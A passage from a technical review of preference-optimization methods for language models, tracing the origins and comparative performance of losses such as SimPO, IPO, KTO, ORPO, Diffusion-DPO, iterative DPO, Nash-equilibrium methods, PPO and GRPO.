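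SimPO uses the same score that RRHF used thirteen months earlier, multiplied by β, though the two losses differ. Meng's team call RRHF's score "similar to SimPO's reward function", but only when listing the methods they compared. Where they derive the score, they cite its use in choosing between candidate texts and in answering multiple-choice questions. PRO, from June 2023, is even closer to SimPO. With two responses, the ranking term in PRO's basic form is SimPO's loss with β set to 1 and no margin. Meng's team did not include PRO in their comparison. Meta had also already used a margin in the reward-model loss for Llama 2-Chat. All of SimPO's parts had therefore been published by July 2023, and the paper adds the combination and the evidence that it works.

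### Families of losses

The resemblance among these losses is partly mathematical. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that several of them have the form

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[f(\beta h)\big]$$

where $f$ is a convex function, one whose graph never bends downwards. DPO uses $f(u)=-\log\sigma(u)$. IPO uses $(u-\tfrac12)^2$, apart from a constant factor, and the hinge $\max(0,1-u)$ gives SLiC's ranking loss with a reference model added. The choice of $f$ determines what happens to a pair that the policy already ranks correctly: DPO keeps pushing more and more gently, SLiC stops, and IPO pulls back. Six of IPO's seven authors also worked on this paper, which came out four months after theirs. Meng and colleagues describe SimPO as another member of the family.

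Other researchers have grouped the methods differently. Ethayarajh's team defined a class of "human-aware" losses that includes DPO, KTO and PPO's clipped objective but excludes SLiC. In *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025) derived SimPO and several lesser-known methods from one information-theoretic scheme by choosing different prior distributions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) sorts the methods by their preference model, by how they limit the policy's movement and by whether they need a reference model. A loss can belong to all of these families, so we can infer little from its membership about whether two groups found it separately.

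Nobody has an exact count of the variants. The 2025 survey by Liu and colleagues classifies about 170 works, judging by its references, but some of these analyse or apply DPO rather than change the loss. Some methods in the survey share a name, with three called SPO and two called CPO. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) lists CPO among recent variants of DPO but cites a 2017 reinforcement learning paper for it.

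Because these losses differ only in $f$, a program can search for new ones. In June 2024 Chris Lu, Samuel Holt, Claudio Fanconi and others did this in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 write a loss function as code, trained a model with it, gave GPT-4 the score and asked for another. The best result, DiscoPOP, blends DPO's logistic loss with an exponential one in proportions that depend on the margin. It also worked on tasks not used in the search.

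### What equal tuning leaves

A new method's inventors have more reason to tune it than to tune its rivals, but Meng's team did search for good settings for each of their eight baselines. They found that IPO, KTO and ORPO all scored below DPO on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 in every setup, and only SimPO came out ahead. When Liu's group then ran the same objectives in much the same setup but tested them on instruction following, reasoning and knowledge, SimPO's lead disappeared.

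Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough comparison in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They tested eight losses with the same SFT model, data and search over at least six values of β and four learning rates. ORPO has no β, so they added one. The table includes their results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama on Reddit summaries and an 8-billion-parameter Llama on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical requests. The table's first two columns are averages over the four starting models that Meng's and Liu's groups used.

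| | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length (Meng) | Six reasoning and knowledge tests (Liu) | Reddit summaries (Gorbatovski) | Arena-Hard (Gorbatovski) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.1 | 33.3 | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | 20.5 | 33.3 | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| KTO | 21.2 | 33.7 | – | – |
| ORPO | 20.0 | 34.0 | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| SimPO | 30.1 | 33.2 | 91.6 | 21.5 |

IPO did worse than DPO in Meng's tests, but with equal tuning the two performed about the same. IPO is meant to correct DPO's tendency to overfit, which is a real problem in theory. However, teams usually train for only about one pass through the preference data, and Azar's group had noted that stopping early also limits overfitting.

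SimPO kept some of its lead over DPO, scoring 2.5 points higher on Arena-Hard. That gap is within the margin of error, but SimPO also scored highest on the test when Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mistral 7B. They conclude that every tuned method does about as well as DPO or worse. This fits the results on summaries well but is slightly too strong for SimPO and ORPO at this size. SimPO's β and γ are awkward to set, and *ξ-DPO* (2026) replaces them with a single number calculated from the reward gaps in the data before training.

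ORPO was designed to remove the separate SFT stage, but it did well only after Gorbatovski's team put that stage back. In a separate experiment with the 8-billion-parameter model, one-stage ORPO won 14.8% of length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 comparisons. Applying only its odds-ratio term after a separate SFT stage raised this to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. Meng's team had also got better results by starting ORPO from an SFT model. The one-stage method that Hong and colleagues proposed therefore does save a training stage, but it lowers quality. The SFT stage can be small, since all eight losses reached at least 95% of their full score when it used only about a tenth of its data.

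Liu's tests partly reproduce KTO's gain in mathematics. On the harder problems, KTO scored 12.0% and DPO 7.1% when both started from an SFT version of Mistral 7B, the same family of model as in the GSM8K experiment. With the other three starting models, the two were within a point of each other. Liu and colleagues write that ORPO had the highest average on both SFT models, but in their table SLiC-HF, KTO and SimPO had higher averages on Llama 3. Both chat models scored slightly lower after training with DPO or any of the four variants, so these tests may be more useful for showing how preference training hurts performance than for showing which loss is best.

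Gorbatovski's group found that the difference that mattered most was whether a loss compares the two responses or treats them separately. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO use the gap between the responses, whereas the other four losses push each preferred response up and each rejected one down separately. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, every loss of the first kind beat every loss of the second, with Arena-Hard scores of 19.0 to 21.5 against 13.5 to 17.3. If the losses were interchangeable, a split that clean would occur by chance once in 70 times. The two kinds did about equally well on summaries and with the smaller model. The researchers suggest that separate pushing wastes some of a model's capacity on raising or lowering all the scores for a prompt together, which doesn't help it choose between answers. KTO, which was not in the study, also treats each response separately, which makes it sensible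 for thumbs-up data but a doubtful choice where pairs exist.

All of these comparisons used fixed datasets, so they do not cover online training, where a different loss may work better. Most used a GPT-4 model as the judge.

Researchers still continue to propose new variants. In October 2026, *LSC-DPO* compared its method with ten earlier ones, including all four described here, using the same two datasets as Zephyr three years before. That same month, *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* tried IPO, KTO, ORPO and CPO on two tasks that involved writing Amazon reviews in a particular user's style. None consistently beat DPO and some were noticeably worse, so it used DPO for the rest of the project.

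## Which extensions of DPO did several groups publish at once?

Five times between November 2023 and May 2024, several groups published nearly the same extension of DPO, or of RLHF more broadly, within days or months of one another. The five extensions were adapting DPO to images, adding a term to keep preferred responses probable, repeating training on fresh samples, rewarding exploration, and dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption. All of the groups built on published preference methods, so their work was less independent than Zermelo's was from Bradley and Terry's. It is less clear whether the groups also took the extensions from one another.

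### DPO for images

An image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture appears. DPO needs the probability of the finished output, which is hard to compute here because many different sequences of steps can end in the same picture. In November 2023 two teams applied DPO to the individual steps instead:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}\right)$$

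Here $c$ is the prompt, $x_t$ is the image with $t$ steps of noise left, and $w$ and $l$ mark the preferred and rejected images.

Bram Wallace and colleagues, including Rafael Rafailov and Stefano Ermon from the DPO team, called their version Diffusion-DPO. As *Inversion-DPO* (2025) explains, they replaced the unknown probability of an image with the evidence lower bound, a standard quantity that can be calculated. The method adds noise to finished images and trains the model to predict that noise better for the preferred image than for the rejected one. It can therefore learn offline from Pick-a-Pic, an existing collection of people's choices between images.

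*Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) presented D3PO, which trains a diffusion model on its own denoising steps. People choose between two finished images, and the method treats every step towards the chosen image as better than the matching step towards the other. Training on all the steps together would have taken over 100 gigabytes of memory. In a test with 300 prompts, raters preferred D3PO's images 55.7% of the time, against 18.7% for the best of three alternatives.

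Yang and colleagues believed theirs was the first work to fine-tune diffusion models without a reward model. Their review of related work does not mention Wallace's Diffusion-DPO paper, which had appeared one day earlier. Four months later, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) applied Diffusion-DPO to image models with 2 and 8 billion parameters.

### Why preferred responses lose probability

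DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two responses, so it can fall while both become less probable. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, illustrate this with three possible responses whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one comparison, in which A beat B. Starting from their reference probabilities, here are two possible results of training with β at 0.1:

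| | A (preferred) | B (rejected) | C (not in the data) | DPO loss | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Result 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Result 2 | 20% | 2% | 78% | 0.58 | 0.21 |

DPO gives both results the same loss because A is ten times as probable as B in each, even though the second model mostly writes the worst response.

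In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) produced this effect by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. This drop was harmless because variants such as "yes" became more likely. When they trained a smaller model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely.

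Similar responses have similar representations inside the network. Raising one and lowering the other therefore largely cancel out, and what remains of the update can favour a third response. Razin and colleagues measured the similarity as

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the network's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, and the groups with higher scores always lost more probability.

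When the team trained the chat version of Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal to favour the other.

*From r to Q* (2024), by Rafailov, Hejna, Park and Finn, offers a different explanation. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the negative of a KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. If developers first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses, as the DPO paper recommends, those responses must on average lose probability. This can't be the whole cause, because Razin's team also saw the fall in models trained without that fine-tuning.

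### Adding a likelihood term

Four papers published between January and May 2024 added a term that rewards the policy for giving the preferred response a high probability:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}-\lambda\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}$ is DPO's loss or a close variant of it. In the example above, the new term is 0.11λ for the first result and 1.61λ for the second, so training now favours the first.

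The first of the four, *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (CPO), had a different purpose. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) wanted a translation model to avoid good but imperfect translations. They removed DPO's reference model to save memory and time, then added the likelihood term to keep the policy close to the preferred translations. They credit the term to earlier work by Hejna and others, and do not present it as a cure for falling probability. On translations out of English, an automatic judge scored their starting model at 82.7, DPO at 82.1 and CPO at 85.7. The same judge had helped choose the training pairs, but human raters also preferred CPO's translations in a Chinese-to-English test.

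In February, Arka Pal and colleagues directly addressed the falling probability of preferred responses with DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty only when a preferred response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. They suspected that pairs of responses differing by only a few words caused the fall, but in Razin's tests that kind of similarity did not predict it.

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (April 2024) used the likelihood term, divided by length, to teach reasoning. They had Llama 2-Chat write 30 solutions to each GSM8K problem and paired correct ones with incorrect ones. One round of training raised accuracy from 55.6% to 73.1%, while DPO without the term, trained on the same pairs, reached 61.8%. They cite DPO-Positive, CPO and ORPO for related observations, and call ORPO concurrent although it appeared seven weeks earlier.

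In May, Liu and colleagues derived the term from theory. They looked for the policy that does best against a pessimistic reward function, one that fits the comparisons but otherwise gives the policy as little reward as possible. Unfamiliar responses such as C then get no reward that the comparisons don't support. When DPO's expression replaces the reward, the pessimistic part of the objective becomes ordinary imitation. Liu's team acknowledge that DPO-Positive and ORPO have similar components, and present the theoretical justification as their contribution. They named their method RPO, while Pang's team had called theirs Iterative RPO.

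RRHF and SLiC-HF had both included such a term in spring 2023, before any of the four papers. DPO left it out, so in a sense the four papers put it back.

The remedy isn't always necessary. *AIPO* (2024) reports a variant of DPO whose performance improved even as both probabilities fell, though the paper still adds the likelihood term for stability. In Razin's refusal experiment, the term prevented the damage, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses worked better. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same defect in image models, where Diffusion-DPO can make a model worse at reconstructing preferred images as well as rejected ones. *Gradient-Gated DPO* proposed another fix for language models as late as May 2026.

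### Repeated rounds on fresh samples

Pang's team also trained in rounds, as two groups had done with DPO in December 2023. In each round, the current policy generates new responses, a reward model ranks them, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs.

Wei Xiong and colleagues arrived at this through a theoretical analysis of learning the KL-constrained objective from preferences. Nine days later, Jing Xu and colleagues published the pairwise Cringe loss, which contrasts the tokens of a rejected response with other tokens to which the model assigns high probability. They trained with it in rounds and did the same with DPO for comparison. Both groups were extending familiar practice, since Xiong and his co-author Hanze Dong had already used repeated rounds in RAFT, and Anthropic had retrained its assistant weekly in 2022.

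Pang's results show that fresh samples help. A second round raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73.1% to 78.0%, whereas doubling the number of pairs in a single round raised it only to 74.8%. The third and fourth rounds reached 81.1% and 81.6%, so the gains soon shrank, perhaps because every round used the same problems.

Other groups changed where the preference pairs came from. In January 2024, SPIN, by Zixiang Chen and colleagues, always treated a human-written answer as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser, so the model has nothing left to learn once its answers are as good as the human ones.

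### Rewarding exploration

Fresh samples bring little new information if the policy keeps writing the same kind of response. In the last week of May 2024, three groups added a bonus for trying something else:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The details vary, but the new term lowers the probability of typical responses, which leaves more for unusual ones. In the three-response example, its average is −1.59 for the first result and −2.51 for the second. Training minimises the loss, so it now favours the second result, which the likelihood term was meant to prevent. This makes sense only online, where a labeller can reject C if the model starts writing it, and the next round will correct the mistake. With a fixed dataset, nobody would judge C.

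The three methods are VPO, by Shicong Cen and colleagues; SELM, by Shenao Zhang and colleagues; and XPO, by Tengyang Xie and colleagues. VPO covers both online and offline learning, since reversing the sign of its extra term gives an offline method close to Liu's. Zhang's group concentrated on chat models, while Xie's group proved more general results about how many comparisons XPO needs. The XPO paper describes the other two methods as concurrent and independent.

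SELM was less independent of the likelihood papers. Shenao Zhang, Zhihan Liu and Zhaoran Wang worked on both SELM and Liu's pessimistic objective, which appeared three days earlier. The two derivations are nearly the same, except that SELM's is optimistic about unfamiliar responses and Liu's is pessimistic.

### Policies that no other policy beats

The last group of papers started from the Bradley–Terry model's inability to represent cycles. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Any policy that always gives the same response will then lose to another. A policy that gives each response a third of the time wins half its comparisons against every rival. Such a policy solves

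$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that people prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium. Yang and colleagues mention the same idea under an older name, the von Neumann winner, which Miroslav Dudík and others had brought into research on learning from comparisons in 2015.

In December 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind, several of whom had also worked on IPO, introduced Nash learning from human feedback for language models. The method trains a policy against a mixture of that policy and the reference model. In January 2024, Gokul Swamy and colleagues proposed SPO, which rewards each of a policy's samples according to how often it is preferred to the others. They tested it on simulated robots.

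Corby Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft followed with DNO in April, and Yue Wu and colleagues published SPPO in May. SPPO raises a response's log-probability in proportion to how far its win rate against the current policy exceeds 50%. SPO and SPPO both stand for self-play preference optimization.

The practical version of DNO applies DPO's loss to new pairs in each round, so it is hard to distinguish from the repeated training described above. Pang and colleagues discuss DNO alongside those repeated-training methods. In *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) instead put Munos's method and SPPO in a separate category.

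### Why they came together

| Extension | Papers posted | Time from first to last | Conference deadline just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 21 and 22 November 2023 | 1 day | CVPR, 17 November |
| Likelihood term | 16 January, 20 February, 30 April and 26 May 2024 | 19 weeks | NeurIPS, 22 May, for the last paper only |
| Repeated rounds | 18 and 27 December 2023 | 9 days | None close |
| Exploration | 29 May (two papers) and 31 May 2024 | 2 days | NeurIPS, 22 May |
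| Nash equilibrium | 1 December 2023, 8 January, 4 April and 1 May 2024 | 22 weeks | None close |

Authors often post a paper soon after submitting it to a conference, which probably explains the shortest gaps. Both image papers appeared at CVPR 2024, a computer-vision conference. A deadline can move a posting weeks earlier or later, so a one-day gap is weak evidence of when each team had the idea.

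The teams also had the same materials. Anyone who ran DPO could notice the falling probability, because developers often track the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses during training. Rafailov's group studied it using the default settings of the public DPO code. Liu's team reused Zephyr's training setup and tested on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, so they could try a change to the loss without building a new system. Both image teams had Stable Diffusion, an open image model.

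DPO also let researchers derive a new loss by taking an established objective that contained a reward and replacing the reward with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Liu's pessimism and the exploration bonus both came from this substitution. Both principles were already well known in reinforcement learning, so several theorists were likely to try the same step.

The image papers, the exploration papers and the first two papers on repeated rounds are therefore concurrent. They appeared too close together for one to have copied another, though the groups may have heard of one another's work through colleagues. CPO is the closest to an independent invention of the likelihood term, since it appeared before the other three and had a different purpose.

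The later papers are harder to classify. Pang's team had ten weeks to read about DPO-Positive, enough time to adopt a one-line change to a loss, but they may equally have seen the falling probability in their own training curves. Swamy's paper came 38 days after Munos's, which is little time to develop new theory and run robot experiments. Rosset's and Wu's groups published months later and cite both papers, so they didn't find the Nash objective independently. But Wu's paper followed Rosset's by only 27 days, so the two groups may well have developed their algorithms concurrently.

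## Did the simpler objectives replace reinforcement learning?

In early 2024, DPO and similar methods led many academic benchmarks, yet the developers of ChatGPT and Claude had used PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues asked why in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). Between April and June, they and three other groups published papers that compared DPO with PPO, or training on fixed data with training on fresh samples. The comparisons mostly favoured reinforcement learning or fresh samples, although the size of the advantage depended heavily on the task.

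### DPO against PPO

Xu's group first used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with each method. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and called the rest ties. The group also ran DPO in rounds on fresh samples, which narrowed PPO's lead to 36% against 28%. The gaps on other tasks were larger:

| Test | SFT | DPO | DPO in rounds | PPO |
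|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers (SafeRLHF, 7 billion parameters) | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Introductory programming problems (APPS, 34 billion) | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Competition problems (APPS, 34 billion) | 3.9% | – | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| Harder competition problems (CodeContests, 34 billion) | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

DPO in rounds matched PPO on safety, but its answers were much less helpful according to the dataset's own reward model.

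The programming results are less informative about human preferences, because PPO's reward came from running each program on test cases and was almost never wrong. On CodeContests, a model trained with plain DPO on a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs ended up writing meaningless code. Pang's group got an improvement in mathematics that same month from plain DPO on correct and incorrect solutions, so such training does not always fail. On APPS, DPO in rounds is the fairer comparison because it also used test results on the model's own programs, but it still did worse than the SFT model.

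PPO outperformed DPO only after careful tuning. With batches of 64, PPO lowered the score on the introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, well below iterative DPO. Normalising the advantages brought the score back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. A team unaware of these techniques would have concluded that DPO was better.

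*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods more evenly. It trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 with each method on the same preference data and averaged the results of 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher with all five datasets, but by only 0.1 to 1.2 points, averaging 0.7. Its largest gains over DPO were in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), but it scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. The safety gain came almost entirely from one dataset, votes from the public website Chatbot Arena. After training on it, DPO scored 67.3 on safety and PPO 79.4. With each of the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other.

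The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train the same model on each of 14 datasets, the average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised PPO's score on school mathematics from 53.0% to 58.0%, but its overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8.

### Fixed data against fresh samples

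PPO differs from DPO in several ways at once, since it has a reward model, a different loss and a supply of fresh responses. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the IPO loss throughout and changed only where the responses came from. Offline training used a fixed dataset, while online training used pairs written by the current policy and ranked by a preference model trained on that same dataset. A larger, 11-billion-parameter model stood in for human judges.

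Online training reached a higher peak than offline training on all four datasets, and generally did better at any given KL divergence from the SFT model. The team had searched over settings only for the offline runs, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain why those runs did worse.

The researchers tested the most obvious explanation, that online training does better because it sees more varied responses. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. This helped little, except on the Chatbot Arena data. Training on the pairs in their original order would have repeated the online run exactly, so the order of the examples mattered as well as their content. Better responses did not explain the difference either, since a dataset written by the final, highly successful online policies produced poor offline policies. Offline training improved when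 the data was close to what the starting policy would write, which resembles the first stage of online training.

The offline policies were also better than the online policies at classifying responses, but worse at generating them. Used as classifiers, the offline policies picked the preferred response in 60–70% of the dataset's pairs, compared with less than 50% for the online policies.

Xu's group explains most clearly how offline training can fail. As the earlier three-response example showed, DPO's loss can fall while most of the probability moves to a response C that appears in no comparison. In Xu's version, the reference model never produces C, yet a policy that produces it 90% of the time can still minimise the loss, and nothing in a fixed dataset can correct this. Under PPO, the policy incurs a KL penalty for producing C, and the reward model scores C too. That score may also be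 too high, but people can then compare the new responses and retrain the reward model.

Fresh samples do not always justify the extra computation. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that they help most when the best responses are rare in the reference model's output. When those responses are already common, offline imitation can be enough. They also found a separate benefit from losses that lower the probability of bad responses, as DPO and PPO do but plain imitation does not. Four of DPO's six authors worked on this paper, so support for online sampling was not limited to DPO's rivals.

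### When are the two approaches equivalent?

The online advantage is puzzling because the reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO. Neither the reward model nor the policy's own samples can contain more information about people's preferences than those comparisons do. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same reward functions, the policy can represent the best DPO solution, and training finds the exact optimum.

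They then tried to create those conditions. Using OpenAI's Reddit summaries, they trained reward models and DPO policies from the same SFT checkpoint on the same data. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. Online training still did better, by 10 to 12 percentage points in a test with datasets of different sizes. It even improved a policy already trained with DPO, without new human judgements.

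Their explanation is that judging is often easier to learn than writing. In a maze, a judge can learn from a few examples that a route should reach the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction. A reward model can therefore learn a simple rule that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are good by that rule. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but are not good by any simple rule.

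This predicts that the advantage vanishes when judging is as hard as writing, and Swamy and colleagues tested that. With two-word summaries, which leave little to plan, online training gained at most about one point. They also replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing that summary, which makes it as hard as writing a summary that scores well, and online training gained nothing.

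In July 2025 *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* disputed this explanation. It agreed that the reward implied by a language model's probabilities generalises worse than a separate reward model's, but attributed this to a greater reliance on superficial features of individual tokens. If so, a DPO policy could misjudge a good answer because of its wording, even when the answer is easy to check. Both explanations give developers a reason to train a separate reward model.

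Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out what happens with unlimited data when a network is too limited to express the right answer:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the best policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF at least as good | Either may win |

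So neither method is better in principle. In practice, a policy is harder to learn than a reward model, because the probability it assigns to each token has to reflect the value of everything that might follow, while a reward model only has to score the finished response.

Shi and colleagues found that reward models have a further advantage when data is limited and people care about only a few features. If the true reward depends on $k$ features out of $d$, the reward model's error after $n$ comparisons can shrink in proportion to $k\log d/n$, whereas DPO's is at least proportional to $d/n$. For 10 features out of 1,000, ignoring constants, that is 69/n against 1,000/n. The faster rate requires choosing the best small set of features, which is usually impractical. Their practical method has a weaker guarantee, which does not establish an advantage where the lower bound on DPO's error applies.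 In small experiments with GPT-2, though, separate reward models learned more from a few thousand comparisons than DPO did.

A limited policy can also make DPO's results depend heavily on which pairs people compare. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities in proportion to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At the start, $\theta=0$ and the three responses are equally likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises $\theta$ so that A beats C by the right amount, but this also makes B, the best response, less likely. With β at 1, the result is about 67% A, 9% B and 24% C, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.85. Given an accurate reward model,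 RLHF would lower $\theta$ instead. Real language models are limited too, because they have billions of adjustable numbers but far more possible responses.

The most recent challenge is less convincing. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence holds only if the ideal RLHF policy gives each preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. That can fail when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. Suppose the reference model is 33 times as likely to write the rejected response, the true rewards differ by 0.2 and β is 0.1. The ideal RLHF policy is still 4.5 times as likely to write the rejected response. With enough comparisons, the DPO objective has its optimum at the same ratio, because its derivation needs only the change from the reference model. The example therefore shows a weakness that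 the two methods share. Yang and colleagues also warn that, in practice, a policy can have a healthy DPO loss and still give the wrong response a higher probability, which is the mismatch that SimPO was meant to counter. Their remedy adds a constraint to the objective and is another method called CPO.

### Removing the value model

While some researchers were replacing reinforcement learning, others were simplifying it. In October 2023, Ziniu Li and colleagues introduced ReMax, which did without PPO's value model. In February 2024, Arash Ahmadian and colleagues published another such method in *Back to Basics*, and Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a third, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath*.

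All three go back to REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. It changes the policy in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $b$ is a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect on this prompt. Responses that beat the baseline become more probable and the rest less so. A baseline that doesn't depend on the response leaves the average direction unchanged but makes it much less noisy. PPO's value model supplies one, but the newer methods get it from the policy's own responses. ReMax uses the reward of the response the model produces when it always picks the most probable next token. Ahmadian's group used the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. GRPO uses the average of the whole group and divides by the standard deviation:

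$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose that a model writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only the first is correct:

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus average of the other three | Reward minus group average | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The third and fourth columns differ only by a factor of three quarters, so Ahmadian's baseline and GRPO's are nearly the same. The important difference is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation (0.43 here), which gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right. GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping and a KL penalty, and gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

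*Back to Basics* and *DeepSeekMath* came out in the same month, so neither could have drawn on the other's published version. ReMax had come out four months earlier, so both groups could have read it. The group baseline was older still. Lambert cites a 2019 paper by Max Welling and others, "Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!" The three methods are best described as concurrent applications of known techniques to language models. Researchers also disagree about how much of PPO is necessary. Ahmadian's group argued that REINFORCE may be enough, while Tajwar and colleagues found PPO more robust when training reuses the same samples for several updates.

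### What developers chose

DeepSeek used GRPO for its general model as well as for mathematics. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) credits the GRPO stage with bringing the model closer to human preferences and improving its benchmark scores, especially where supervised fine-tuning examples were scarce. DeepSeek then used GRPO to train R1, its model for step-by-step reasoning. In March 2025, Swamy's group observed that developers of the most capable models almost always trained a reward model and then used it online, and that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also relied on reinforcement learning.

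The two approaches overlap, however. Swamy's group lists Meta's Llama 3 among the models trained with a reward model, while Yang's group cites it alongside Zephyr and Tülu 2 when introducing DPO. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a developer can use a reward model to rank new responses and then train on the resulting pairs with DPO. This keeps DPO's simple loss but gives up much of its original appeal, since it again requires a reward model and extensive sampling.

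DPO thus replaced PPO for many teams with a fixed set of comparisons and a small budget, for whom losing about a point on average was an acceptable trade-off. Reinforcement learning remained in use where a program could check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, or where developers could afford to keep sampling.

### Which expertise still mattered

GRPO made some of what people had learned about using PPO unnecessary. Its users don't have to decide how to initialise a value model, train it in advance or spread credit across tokens with $\lambda$. They still have to tune the KL penalty, clipping and batch size.

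Choosing the problems became more important. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that if all four answers in a group are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If a model solves a problem half the time, this happens in 12.5% of groups. At a success rate of 90%, it happens in 66%, so about two thirds of the computing spent on sampling is wasted. The paper's remedy is to store the useful groups and update the model only once they fill a batch. This resembles Dynamic Sampling, a technique from the 2025 system DAPO.

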